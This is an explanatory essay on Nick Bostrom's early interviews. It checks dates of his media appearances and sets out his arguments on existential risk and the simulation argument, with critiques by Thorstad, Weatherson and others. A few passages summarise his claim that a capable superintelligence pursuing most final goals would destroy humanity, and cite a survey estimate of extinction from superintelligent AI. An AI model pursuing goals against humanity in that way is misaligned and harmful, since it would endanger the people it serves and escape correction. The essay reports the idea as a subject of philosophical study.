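# Nick Bostrom on Big Think and in interviews before 2015: existential risk, the simulation argument and superintelligence

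## What Big Think's pages and the institute's media list show

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who writes about the long-term future of humanity. He has a background in philosophy, theoretical physics, computational neuroscience, logic and artificial intelligence, and received his doctorate from the London School of Economics in 2000. He was a professor at Oxford until recently and, according to the biography on his website, now works at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a nonprofit he founded. His books include *Anthropic Bias* (2002) and *Superintelligence* (2014).

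Three of Bostrom's arguments have reached people well beyond academic philosophy. In 2002 he introduced the concept of existential risk, a risk of extinction for Earth-originating intelligent life or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He argues that even a fairly small reduction in such risk has enormous expected value. His 2003 simulation argument holds that at least one of three propositions is true: humanity will very probably die out before reaching a "posthuman" stage, with the computing power to simulate its own ancestors in great numbers; any civilisation at that stage is extremely unlikely to run many such simulations; or we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation. He also argues that a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, would threaten human survival. In the Oxford University Press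 interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), he explained that most of the final goals it might have would lead to humanity's destruction if it were capable enough to achieve them in full.

Big Think, a website of short filmed interviews with experts, has a five-minute video of Bostrom on superintelligence, almost certainly posted in 2023. No Big Think interview with him from before 2015 is known. This is decent evidence that there was none, but not proof, because the surviving records of what Big Think filmed and of whom Bostrom spoke to are both incomplete.

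Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. It brought philosophers together with computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to work on what its members called big-picture questions for human civilisation. According to the institute, the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. For nearly all of the period in which he became a public figure, Bostrom had the backing of an institute that kept a record of its dealings with the press.

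Peter Hopkins and Victoria Montgomery-Brown, two former producers of the American interview programme *Charlie Rose*, founded Big Think in 2007 after meeting on a project to digitise the programme's tapes. The site launched in 2008 with only video and added blogs and articles in 2009. By March 2012 its archive reportedly held more than 12,000 clips from more than 2,000 experts. Freethink Media now owns the site, according to Big Think's *Our Mission*. Bostrom's striking views about the end of the world would have made him an obvious guest at any point in those years, so it is reasonable to expect an early interview.

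### One video under two titles

The site's contributor page for him, Big Think's *Nick Bostrom*, lists a single five-minute video. The same interview is titled "Nick Bostrom on the birth of superintelligence" on the site and "The intelligence explosion: Nick Bostrom on the future of AI" on YouTube. Video Highlight's *The intelligence explosion*, a page from a service that summarises YouTube videos, reproduces the YouTube description, which contains the same summary, word for word, as Big Think's *Nick Bostrom on the birth of superintelligence*. The description also links to a transcript on Big Think's site, in a series called The Big Think Interview, and divides the video into five chapters. The chapter on existential risks runs for less than a minute and a half, and the simulation argument does not come up.

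Big Think's page for the video has a full transcript but no date. The earliest dated trace of the video is a repost from 10 April 2023 in *Archive for the ‘robotics/AI’ category* (2023), on the blog of Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that collects technology news, so the video was online by then. Its YouTube description links to a Big Think article by someone who had signed "the 'pause AI' letter", the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month halt to the training of the most powerful AI systems. If the description included that link from the start, the video was uploaded at most a few weeks before the repost. This is an inference, since people do edit YouTube descriptions later, and the exact day is unknown, but 2023 looks like a safe estimate.

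The available evidence doesn't settle when the interview was filmed. The biography next to the video describes *Superintelligence* as a New York Times bestseller that helped start a worldwide conversation about AI, so it must have been written after the book came out in 2014. It also credits Bostrom with two appearances on *Foreign Policy*'s list of 100 global thinkers, which a profile on the podcast host Podbean dates to 2009 and 2015. That makes 2015 the earliest possible year for the biography, but the footage could be older, since a website can attach a new biography to an old recording. In the video, Bostrom introduces himself as the head of the institute, which was true from 2005 to 2024. He also remarks on how much interest there has been in AI "in recent years", which fits the 2020s better than 2010, though he could have said it in 2014. Nothing points to an early recording, and the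 ordinary assumption is that Big Think filmed the interview not long before publishing it.

Big Think could have published an early interview with Bostrom even though its contributor page for him has only one entry. The surviving copy of that page appears to come from a development version of Big Think's subscription service, and the page for the video asks visitors to log in or become members. A subscription library may hold only a selection of what the company has filmed. Big Think may also have removed or retitled old clips, as a publisher with more than 12,000 of them is likely to do eventually.

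The size of the archive is also weak evidence against a missing interview. If experts averaged six clips each, a session with Bostrom in, say, 2010 would probably have produced several separately titled videos, giving people who repost material about AI and human extinction several chances to pick one up. Old web videos often disappear, so all of them could have dropped out of sight, but this is a little less likely than if Big Think had typically published one clip per guest.

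Someone could also misremember a written article as an interview. Big Think has published articles since 2009, and some may well discuss Bostrom's ideas, especially the simulation argument, but no such article from before 2015 has turned up either.

### What the institute recorded

The Future of Humanity Institute published a list of its staff's media appearances, with several hundred entries up to May 2015. The name Big Think does not appear in it.

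The institute's list records even minor media appearances. It includes student newspapers at Oxford, a science paper produced by pupils at Eton College, the *Chilliwack Times* in Canada, a rock music radio station and a training video that the BBC made for internal use. Staff also noted an interview about malfunctioning consumer gadgets and another about diet pills. The list covers video made for the web too, as one entry is a filmed interview for the website of *Global Policy*, an academic journal. One would therefore expect it to include an interview with Big Think, whose YouTube channel had passed 20 million views by March 2012.

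Still, the list clearly includes only three of six pre-2015 interviews that other sources document independently. These three are a long audio conversation in The Future And You's *September 10, 2008 Episode* and two magazine pieces by the journalist Ross Andersen, one in *The Atlantic* and one in *Aeon*. The list has no clear match for a 25-minute podcast from the University of Oxford (2008), the *Video Interview of Nick Bostrom by Adam Ford* (2013), or the 2014 interview with Oxford University Press.

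The list therefore includes three of the six. Two of the three omissions came from Oxford's own outlets, though, and staff may not have thought of those as media appearances. Without those two, the list includes three of four. If the institute would have recorded a Big Think interview with a probability between a half and three quarters, the lack of an entry should reduce the odds that one took place to between a half and a quarter of what they were before. These figures are only a rough guide to the strength of the evidence, because six cases are very few and nobody chose them at random. The missing entry is real evidence against an interview, but it would not give someone who clearly remembered watching such a clip in 2011 a reason to give up the memory.

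The institute's media list is untidy in other ways. It mixes Bostrom's entries with those of colleagues, such as the many interviews about Giving What We Can, a charity pledge organisation, or about drugs that improve memory, and the surviving copy has no year headings. One entry describes an interview about the institute and its interdisciplinary work for a British magazine called "Catastrophe". This may be a slip for the journal *Collapse*, whose first volume contains a long conversation with Bostrom on the same subject, Collapse's *Existential Risk (Interview)*. If so, a Big Think entry could also have the wrong outlet name, and a search for "Big Think" would miss it. The institute was also still adding old items to its website years later, and lists compiled that way tend to omit things. Future of Humanity Institute's *The Atlantic. Interviewed about existential risks* (2015) has a posting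 date of 16 December 2015, but the interview is from early 2012.

The biography on Big Think's site credits Bostrom with more than 1,000 media interviews. Some of those must date from after the institute's media list ends, when *Superintelligence* had made him much more sought after. But the list has only several hundred entries, shared among several researchers, so it can cover only part of that total.

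### Interviews that do have an early date

There are plenty of interviews with Bostrom from before 2015 to hear or read outside Big Think. Most of the dates are straightforward. The Future of Humanity Institute's website *Existential Risk* gives exact publication dates for both of Andersen's pieces. The media list dates the *Atlantic* interview to February, but the magazine published it on 6 March 2012. Presumably the two men spoke in February.

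The list dates the *Global Policy* video only to July, but the entries around it suggest the year was 2012. A BBC interview from August, a few lines above it, covers the Paralympics and the ethics of technical enhancement, which fits the London Games of 2012. The *Atlantic* interview from February 2012 appears further down in the same run of entries.

The Oxford Martin School reposted the September 2014 interview as *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, with a note that it first appeared on the blog of Oxford University Press, Bostrom's publisher. The institute belonged to the school, a research centre at the university, so people sometimes cite the interview under the school's name and sometimes under the publisher's.

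The university's podcast also has two entries, and University of Oxford's *Nick Bostrom*, the index of his recordings there, gives 31 August 2008 for one and 12 September for the other. The same index has several of his lectures from these years, among them a talk on the future of humanity for Oxford alumni, dated October 2010. Leaving lectures aside, the early interviews with a known date are these:

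- August or September 2008: a podcast from the University of Oxford, in which Oliver Lewis talks to Bostrom about global catastrophic risks and the simulation argument (audio, 25 minutes).
- 10 September 2008: The Future And You, hosted by Stephen Euin Cobb, on artificial intelligence, human extinction and the simulation argument, among other things (audio, 74 minutes).
- 6 March 2012: "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction", Ross Andersen's interview in *The Atlantic*.
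- July 2012: an interview about existential risk for the website of *Global Policy* (video).
- 2 February 2013: Ford's interview, as posted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (video).
- 25 February 2013: "Omens", Andersen's piece in *Aeon*, on human extinction and artificial intelligence.
- September 2014: the Oxford University Press interview on superintelligence, which the Oxford Martin School republished.

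## Existential risk, as Bostrom explained it to interviewers

Bostrom's shortest spoken account of existential risk comes from the *Global Policy* video, which Oxford Martin School's *The Possibility of Existential Threat* (2012) dates to 26 July 2012. He defined it for the interviewer, Jill Stuart, as a risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, and said that nothing of the kind has happened in human history. (The quotation on *Global Policy*'s page has "earth ridden or intelligent life", presumably a transcriber's mishearing of "Earth-originating intelligent life".) Bostrom had used nearly the same definition in *Existential Risks* (2002).

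The second half of the definition covers disasters that leave people alive. When Andersen (2012) interviewed him for *The Atlantic*, Bostrom gave the example of a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Past tyrannies eventually fell, but new technology could make it much easier to watch a whole population and weed out dissidents, so a regime that had it might last forever. In the 2002 paper, a Nazi-style Reich that lasted only a decade counts as a horrible event but not an existential one, because humanity could eventually recover.

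Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorted existential risks into four classes. The classes rely on the idea of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has come close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
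- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the value it could have created, and nobody can put this right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

"Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent life, so our descendants evolving into another species would not in itself be a catastrophe. The permanent tyranny would count as stagnation if it blocked new technology, and as flawed realisation if it had mature technology but used it badly.

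When Andersen asked Bostrom why he did not recommend a permanent halt to technological progress, he replied that a halt would also be an existential catastrophe under this definition. He thought progress would be very hard to stop, too. Counting a halt as a catastrophe depends on a value judgement, because it assumes, as Bostrom believes, that there are vastly better ways of living than humans' short lives and limited minds now allow. Someone who doubts this could agree that extinction would be a catastrophe but deny that being stuck with the technology of 2012 would be one.

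### Risks from nature and from technology

Andersen asked why natural risks should worry us less in the short term. Bostrom replied that humans have survived for over 100,000 years, so nature seems unlikely to wipe them out in the next hundred. Such long survival would be improbable if the natural risk were high. If natural hazards had a 1% chance of wiping us out each century, the chance of lasting a thousand centuries would be 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. At 0.1% per century, it would be better than 1 in 3.

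Another approach is to study each hazard separately. Craters on the Earth and the Moon indicate how often impacts of a given size occur. By the 2002 paper's estimate, a body at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half a million years, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century, and it would probably have to be larger to kill everyone. In 2012 Bostrom added that astronomers had checked most of the big asteroids and found none on a collision course.

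Humanity may have come close to extinction before. Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* reported that Bostrom opened a 2008 conference in Oxford by mentioning the Toba super-eruption of about 73,000 years ago, which may have left fewer than 500 fertile women among our ancestors, though some researchers dispute this.

New technologies have no comparable track record. In the *Atlantic* interview, Bostrom compared making discoveries to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity doesn't know a ball's colour before drawing it and cannot put it back. So far the balls have been white or grey, but a black one would be a disastrous discovery. Nuclear weapons happen to require highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very difficult to get. If it had been possible to make a bomb by baking sand in a microwave oven, Bostrom said, civilisation would presumably have been doomed.

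Among near-term risks, Bostrom was most concerned about synthetic biology. The gene sequences of smallpox and the 1918 flu were already on the internet, and he expected DNA synthesis machines to become powerful enough to print such viruses. The longer-term risks he named included machine intelligence.

We can't work out from this how many black balls are in the urn. The lack of a track record is a reason to be uncertain about new technology, but not a reason to think it will probably kill us. Bostrom's answer in the 2013 paper is that a risk can be serious even if nobody can quantify it, just as a cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether there is a hungry lion inside. That is a good argument for caution, but it gives little support to any particular probability.

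### Observation selection effects

Bostrom explained to Andersen that the argument from survival is weakened by an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because there must be an observer to collect the evidence. A fishing net can produce a similar bias. If you catch a hundred fish in a pond and the longest is three inches, but your net cannot hold anything longer, the catch is no evidence that the pond has no big fish.

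If natural disasters destroyed nearly every species like ours within 100,000 years, the few that remained would look back on an unbroken record of survival. Survivors would see the same record if such disasters were extremely rare. The figure of 1 in 23,000 is the chance that a given species lasts that long at 1% risk per century, but anyone alive to do the calculation afterwards must belong to a species that lasted. Their survival may therefore be much weaker evidence about the risk than it seems.

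How much we can infer from our survival so far about the frequency of existential disasters is unsettled. Bostrom suggested in his 2002 paper that if they were frequent, perhaps we should expect to find ourselves living earlier, as more primitive humans. Whether this is right depends on which observers we should compare ourselves with, and he wrote that nobody had solved that problem.

Estimates based on past frequencies suffer from the same bias. In *Anthropic shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that such estimates systematically understate the rate of any catastrophe that would have left no observers. Craters on the Moon should be a partial check, since an impact there would not have killed anyone. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark considered a more exotic danger, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in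 its path. They assessed the risk indirectly by comparing the Earth's formation date with those of other Earth-like planets. They reasoned that if such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction arrived.

In 2002 Bostrom claimed that the most serious risks come from advanced civilisation. He based this claim on direct study of the hazards and left open whether indirect arguments, such as the argument from survival, add anything.

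He also described a more radical use of observer-based reasoning, the doomsday argument. Roughly 100 billion humans have lived so far. Suppose it seems equally likely at first that there will be 200 billion humans in total or 200 trillion. If you reason as though you were picked at random from everyone who will ever live, your position in the sequence is a thousand times more probable on the smaller total, so the odds shift from even to a thousand to one in favour of an early end. Bostrom told Andersen that he was not at all sure the argument is valid. In his 2002 paper, he had gone further and called it a mistake to apply the argument to our actual case.

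### The 2008 survey

Andersen also asked about an estimate he had found in one of Bostrom's papers, that total existential risk this century is 10–20%. At the same Oxford conference of July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom asked participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100 (*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008). The participants' median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19%, which falls within that range.

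| Cause | Median chance of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 1% |
| Largest nanotechnology accident | 0.5% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 0.03% |

The respondents evidently shared Bostrom's view of where the danger lies, because they put the risk from an engineered pandemic at forty times that from a natural one. But the questionnaire was informal, and people who go to a conference on global catastrophes are more likely than most to think catastrophes are probable. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although some might have meant zero, and they advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The survey is good evidence of what one group believed in 2008, but we can't use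 it to judge whether they were right, since nobody has a track record of forecasting extinctions.

Bostrom's figure in 2002 was higher. He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, though this included outcomes other than extinction and had no time limit.

### Why a tiny reduction could matter so much

Bostrom's ethical case does not depend on the risk being high. His 2013 paper uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% was a much greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because it would also destroy the rest of human history, which might last a billion years.

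Bostrom turned this into a calculation. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Now suppose that someone reduces existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, which is a probability of 10^-8. Multiplying the two gives 10^8, so this minute reduction is worth a hundred million lives in expectation. (Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* has 10^10 for the same sum, which is a hundred times too much.)

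This is his conservative estimate. If most future minds run on computers and humanity spreads through space, he estimates at least 10^52 future lives of ordinary length. He told Andersen the conclusion without numbers, saying that even a very small reduction in existential risk will tend to outweigh eliminating poverty or curing malaria.

From this he derived a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which was to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He presented it as a guide for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and accepted that there are other moral aims.

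The paper's main stated assumptions are that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists or will exist only if we act in a certain way. The calculation also requires us to trust expected value even when the probability is far too small to measure. Nobody could ever confirm a reduction of 10^-8 in the chance of extinction, whereas a donor to a malaria charity can learn roughly what the money did.

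### Do merely possible people count?

Many people would reject the assumption about future lives because they think we have duties to people who exist, or who will exist whatever we do, but no duty to bring anyone into existence. If humanity died out, the 10^16 people who were never born would not exist to suffer the loss. On this view the main victims would be those alive at the time. There were about seven billion people in 2012, so reducing the risk by 10^-8 would save 70 of them in expectation, less than a millionth of the number saved if future lives count.

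Extinction would still matter a great deal on the narrower view. Reducing the risk by a full percentage point would save 70 million living people in expectation, and whether that beats other good causes would depend on the cost. The 2013 paper also gives reasons that do not rely on counting possible people. The philosopher Robert Adams saw the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which we owe some loyalty. We might also have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. By contrast, James Lenman, whose paper is on the Future of Humanity Institute's reading list, argued that it doesn't matter when humanity goes extinct, provided it doesn't happen very soon.

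These other reasons make it plausible that we should try to prevent extinction, but they don't restore the figure of a hundred million lives. The institute more or less concedes this in its FAQ, which describes population ethics as a field without consensus and claims that existential risk is a dominant priority only "given certain moral assumptions".

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument but disputes his arithmetic. Bostrom assumes that avoiding a catastrophe now secures humanity's future. But if the risk is high in this century, it may be high in the next one too, and then humanity will probably not last a billion years.

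Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts with a simple model in which each century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and has value v if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is only four centuries' worth if r is 20%. If we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone, our chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus all that we can expect after it. The gain is therefore fr × v/r, or fv, which doesn't depend on r. Even eliminating this century's risk (f = 1) is worth just one century of human life.

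In this model, Bostrom's figures of a billion people who each live for a hundred years give 10^9 lives per century. At 20% risk per century, surviving the present one is worth 5 × 10^9 lives, so reducing that risk by 10^-8 is worth 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad calculates that if the 20% risk lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.01% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts for fifty centuries, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century. The astronomical numbers therefore depend on a short period of danger followed by a very safe one, and Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting this are weak. If technology made the present dangerous, further advances could well increase the danger.

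In 2013, Bostrom gave reasons for expecting safety. A disaster on one planet could not destroy a civilisation with many self-sustaining space colonies. A technologically mature civilisation would also have fewer dangerous discoveries left to make, and better foresight. These are sensible points, but the first cannot support the 10^16 calculation, which leaves out space colonisation.

There was no agreed answer to Thorstad as of May 2025, when Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked the Effective Altruism Forum whether one existed. In December, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replied to a later paper in which Thorstad makes a related point about cumulative risk. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that we should give some credence to a future in which the risk per century is practically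 zero. If there is a 10% chance that such a state is possible and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first, the value of preventing a catastrophe falls by a factor of 100, which hardly matters when the starting figure is 10^52. The same reduction applied to Bostrom's conservative estimate would still leave a million expected lives.

This reply seems right about the mathematics. A model with constant risk gives a small answer, but someone who is only 99% sure of the model should still get a large one. However, the case then depends on the remaining 1%, and to keep most of the 10^16 lives, the risk would have to stay below roughly one in ten million per century. One reader objected in the comments that this had become a different argument, in which a powerful technology must first remove all other risks. Bentham's Bulldog says only that the odds of very advanced AI doing that are "not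 trivial". Thorstad sets this possibility aside in his 2023 paper as too large a subject for one article.

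## The simulation argument, in his paper and his answers to questions

Whether humanity will survive long enough to develop mature technology also bears on a seemingly unrelated question, which is whether we live in a computer simulation. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, connected the two by arguing that at least one of these propositions is true:

- Early end: almost no civilisation at our level of technology reaches the posthuman stage.
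- No interest: almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations, which are simulations of its own past in enough detail for the simulated people to be conscious.
- Simulation: we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

Bostrom numbers the propositions instead of naming them. An early end can be extinction in the near future, but it also includes a civilisation that collapses for good, or one that stays near our level for a very long time before dying out, because neither reaches the posthuman stage.

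The argument does not favour any one of the three propositions. Someone sure that nearly every civilisation destroys itself can accept it and still believe that we live in the original physical world. This is why Bostrom distinguishes the simulation argument from the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we do live in a simulation. Newspaper coverage can easily blur this distinction. Tierney (2007), in *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*, told readers of *The New York Times* that one "pretty reasonable assumption" of Bostrom's makes it almost a mathematical certainty that we live in a simulation. That conclusion follows only if civilisations reach the posthuman stage and then run many simulations, so Tierney had already ruled out the other two propositions.

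### Minds on computers

The argument assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. Philosophers call this substrate independence, because it means that a mind can exist on silicon as well as in brain tissue. Bostrom needs only a modest version, that copying the computations of a human brain in fine detail, for instance at the level of individual synapses, would be enough. He doesn't argue for it in the paper. People who think that only living tissue can be conscious can reject the argument, since on their view simulated people would have no experiences, and we do.

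His argument also requires posthuman civilisations to have enough computing power. He estimates that simulating one brain takes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, so simulating every human mind in history would take roughly 10^34 to 10^37 operations. (The paper gives 10^33 to 10^36, which is ten times too low, but an error of this size doesn't affect the argument.) By one estimate he cites, a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second, enough to simulate all those minds in about 15 millionths of a second.

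This leaves out the computing power needed to simulate the world around those minds. Bostrom thinks the amount would be small, because the simulators would only have to keep people from noticing anything odd. They could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail when somebody used a microscope. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, gives the same answer to a recent paper by F. Vazza, who argued on astrophysical grounds that a simulation of our universe is nearly impossible. That seems a fair answer to objections that assume every particle must be simulated, though nobody knows how hard it would be to keep the shortcuts consistent for billions of observant people.

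### The formula

Let f be the fraction of civilisations that reach the posthuman stage, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs. If an average of H people live in a civilisation before that stage, then for every civilisation there are H real people and fNH simulated ones. The simulated fraction of all people is

fNH / (fNH + H) = fN / (fN + 1).

If only 1 civilisation in 100 reaches the posthuman stage, and each of those runs 10,000 simulations, then fN is 100 and the simulated fraction is 100/101, or about 99%.

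Simulated people are in the minority only if fN is less than 1. The average N includes posthuman civilisations that run no simulations, so a general lack of interest would lower it. But if the interested ones run a billion simulations each, fewer than one civilisation in a billion can both reach the posthuman stage and be interested. Ordinary pessimism about the future is far from enough, since even a 99% chance of failing to reach that stage would leave f at 0.01. A defender of "early end" has to believe that some danger destroys or permanently holds back almost every civilisation.

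Defending "no interest" requires a similarly extreme claim about what posthumans want. Bostrom suggested to Tierney that they might have better ways to study their past, or might stimulate their pleasure centres directly for fun. They might also have moral rules against simulating people, but he added that immoral things still happen. One rich enthusiast could run a great many simulations, so a moral consensus would have to be enforced very effectively.

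### The mistake and two repairs

In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (2011), Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki, a mathematician at the Jagiellonian University in Poland, reported a mistake in the formula. H cancels out only if the civilisations that run simulations have, on average, as many people before the posthuman stage as civilisations in general. An ancestor simulation covers only the history of the civilisation that runs it, so if that history was short, each simulation contains relatively few people.

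In an example with 100 civilisations, one reaches the posthuman stage after 10^11 people have lived in it and then runs 1,000 simulations. The other 99 never reach that stage, and each has 10^14 people. Here fN = 10, so the formula gives a simulated fraction of 10/11, or 91%. But the simulations contain 1,000 × 10^11 = 10^14 people, and about 10^16 people live outside them, so the true fraction is about 1%.

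Replacing fN with fNr corrects the formula, where r is the average population of the civilisations that reach the posthuman stage divided by the average for all civilisations. In this example r is about 0.001. The same problem can arise when most civilisations reach the posthuman stage, if the few that fail have enormous populations, and all three propositions could then be false together.

Bostrom and Kulczycki's simpler repair assumes that the populations don't differ by an astronomical factor. They show that the conclusion still follows if the factor is no more than a million and there are enough simulations. If the posthuman civilisation in the example ran a billion simulations instead of 1,000, the simulations would contain 10^20 people, and the simulated fraction would be 99.99%. The assumption is easy to believe. If civilisations that run simulations have at least 100 billion people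 beforehand, the others would need an average of more than 10^17 for it to fail. A steady population of 20 billion would take about 100 million years to produce that many people, which is ample time for a civilisation to die out or develop the technology to run simulations.

The other repair uses what we know about our place in history. Suppose we rank people by how close their birth was to the creation of the first processor that could run at 1 MHz, and you are number one billion. Any history has at most one person with that rank, however many people it contains. In the example, the 1,000 simulations contain 1,000 people with your rank, and the 100 real histories contain at most 100. So at least about 91% of the people with your rank live in simulations, even though only 1% of all people do. This works as long as we have no further information that identifies us as real.

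*Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* reports errors in both repaired versions of the argument from *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, which came to light in an attempt to write them out in formal logic. It fixes the errors, but argues that the results are much less impressive than they first appeared, because terms such as "extremely small" mislead readers about the quantities involved. This complaint is reasonable, since Bostrom and Kulczycki treat 99% as enough for "almost certainly" in their appendix, and many people would not describe a 1% chance of reaching the posthuman stage as practically zero.

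### From a fraction to a belief

Even if correct, the formula gives only the fraction of people who live in simulations. To get from that fraction to a belief about yourself, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and nothing else you know bears on whether you are one of them, your credence that you live in a simulation should be x. In effect, you treat yourself as a randomly chosen person with human-type experiences.

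He compares this to a stretch of "junk" DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 30% of the population carry it and you have not taken a test, you should be 30% confident that you carry it, even though the carriers all lead different lives from yours. The principle is weaker than the one behind the doomsday argument, which sets aside your knowledge of which century you live in.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson granted that simulated people will probably far outnumber people who aren't simulated, but denied that we should conclude anything about ourselves from this. In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), he looked for a general rule that would justify the principle. The rule can't be that you should always expect to have a feature that most people have, because you may know that you like spaghetti westerns even if most people don't. Nor can it apply to every feature you are unsure of, as Weatherson showed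 with an invented category, the "suman".

Suppose you stubbed your toe last night while doing such an odd combination of things that hardly anyone else has had the same experience. A suman is either a human who has had that experience or a simulated person who has not. Sumans are about as common as simulated people. If more than 90% of people are simulated, the rule would make you over 90% confident that you are simulated and over 85% confident that you are a suman. Simulated sumans have not had the experience, so you would have to be at least 75% confident that you never had it, even though you know you did.

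Weatherson thinks it would hurt Bostrom's case to reply that "suman" is an artificial category and "simulated" is a natural one, since evidence usually reveals more about natural categories than about contrived ones. It would be strange if everything you have seen had no bearing on whether you are human.

Weatherson also appealed to externalism, the view that your evidence depends partly on the world and not just on how things seem to you. On this view, someone who sees a dagger has different evidence from someone who hallucinates one. Weatherson (2004), in *Philosophy in the Newspapers*, used drinking martinis as an analogy. Even if you can't tell after four martinis that your abilities are worse than they were after two, you may still be able to tell after two that it is safe to walk down the steps. Similarly, real people can simply see that they are not simulated, even if simulated people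 can't tell that they are. In the 2003 paper, Weatherson concluded only that it is reasonable, though not compulsory, to be confident that you are human.

Bostrom replied in 2005. He summarises the reply on his website *The Simulation Argument*, where he says that Weatherson misinterpreted the principle and did not address Bostrom's arguments for it. One of these arguments came up again in September 2011, in emails that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel posted as *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*. If everyone with your observations lived in a simulation, you could deduce that you did too. Bostrom finds it plausible that as the fraction of such people who are simulated rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, your confidence that you are simulated should approach certainty gradually. Otherwise it would have to jump to certainty when the last real person disappeared.

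Schwitzgebel answered that even if 10,000 deluded people have believed they were Napoleon, the real Napoleon should not conclude that his own chance of being Napoleon is 1 in 10,000. Bostrom asked about a person who moves in and out of a simulation on alternate days without noticing. He wrote that people who always bet they were outside would soon lose their children's college funds. One reader objected that an externalist can give different people different advice, telling Napoleon to bet that he is Napoleon and the others not to.

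The people who need such advice can't tell which part applies to them. Napoleon had much evidence that his imitators lacked, such as an army that obeyed him, whereas a person in a good simulation would notice no difference. The person who changes places every day is closer to our situation, and it is hard to see what that person could do better than divide the probability between the places. Still, externalism is a serious position in the theory of knowledge, and Bostrom's argument works only if externalism is wrong, at least about this case. If Weatherson is right, a weaker version of the argument survives, in which the "simulation" possibility is only that almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

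In *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, Birch objected that the argument relies too heavily on our evidence. We estimate the power of future computers by studying the physics around us, but if we may live in a simulation, we may be unable to learn anything about the world outside from that physics. In his FAQ, Bostrom answers this kind of objection by considering both cases. If we are in a simulation, the third proposition is true. If we are not, our evidence about computers is sound, and the argument holds as before. This reply preserves the claim that at least one proposition is true, but it does not establish how many simulations there are if we are in one.

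### How likely Bostrom thinks it is

Asked in the FAQ whether he really believes that we are in a computer simulation, Bostrom says he would give the hypothesis a "substantial probability". He tends to avoid a specific number, partly because it could suggest false precision. He adds that people who accept the argument often find it obvious which proposition is true, but disagree about which one. He considers many of them overconfident.

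That version of the FAQ dates from 2025, but he had used the same phrase long before. Bostrom (2003), in *The Simulation Argument*, an article for the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, suggested spreading one's credence roughly evenly over the three propositions, "giving each of them a substantial probability". This would make the chance that we live in a simulation about one in three. The split is his own judgement about three possibilities for which he sees little evidence either way. The bland indifference principle does not support it, because that principle covers uncertainty about which person you are, and Bostrom says it does not cover uncertainty about which theory is true.

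In August 2007 Bostrom told Tierney that there was a 20% chance that we are living in a simulation, but described this as only a "gut feeling". Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a 2005 work by Bostrom for a similar probability. The difference between 20% and one third means little, because he offered both figures loosely.

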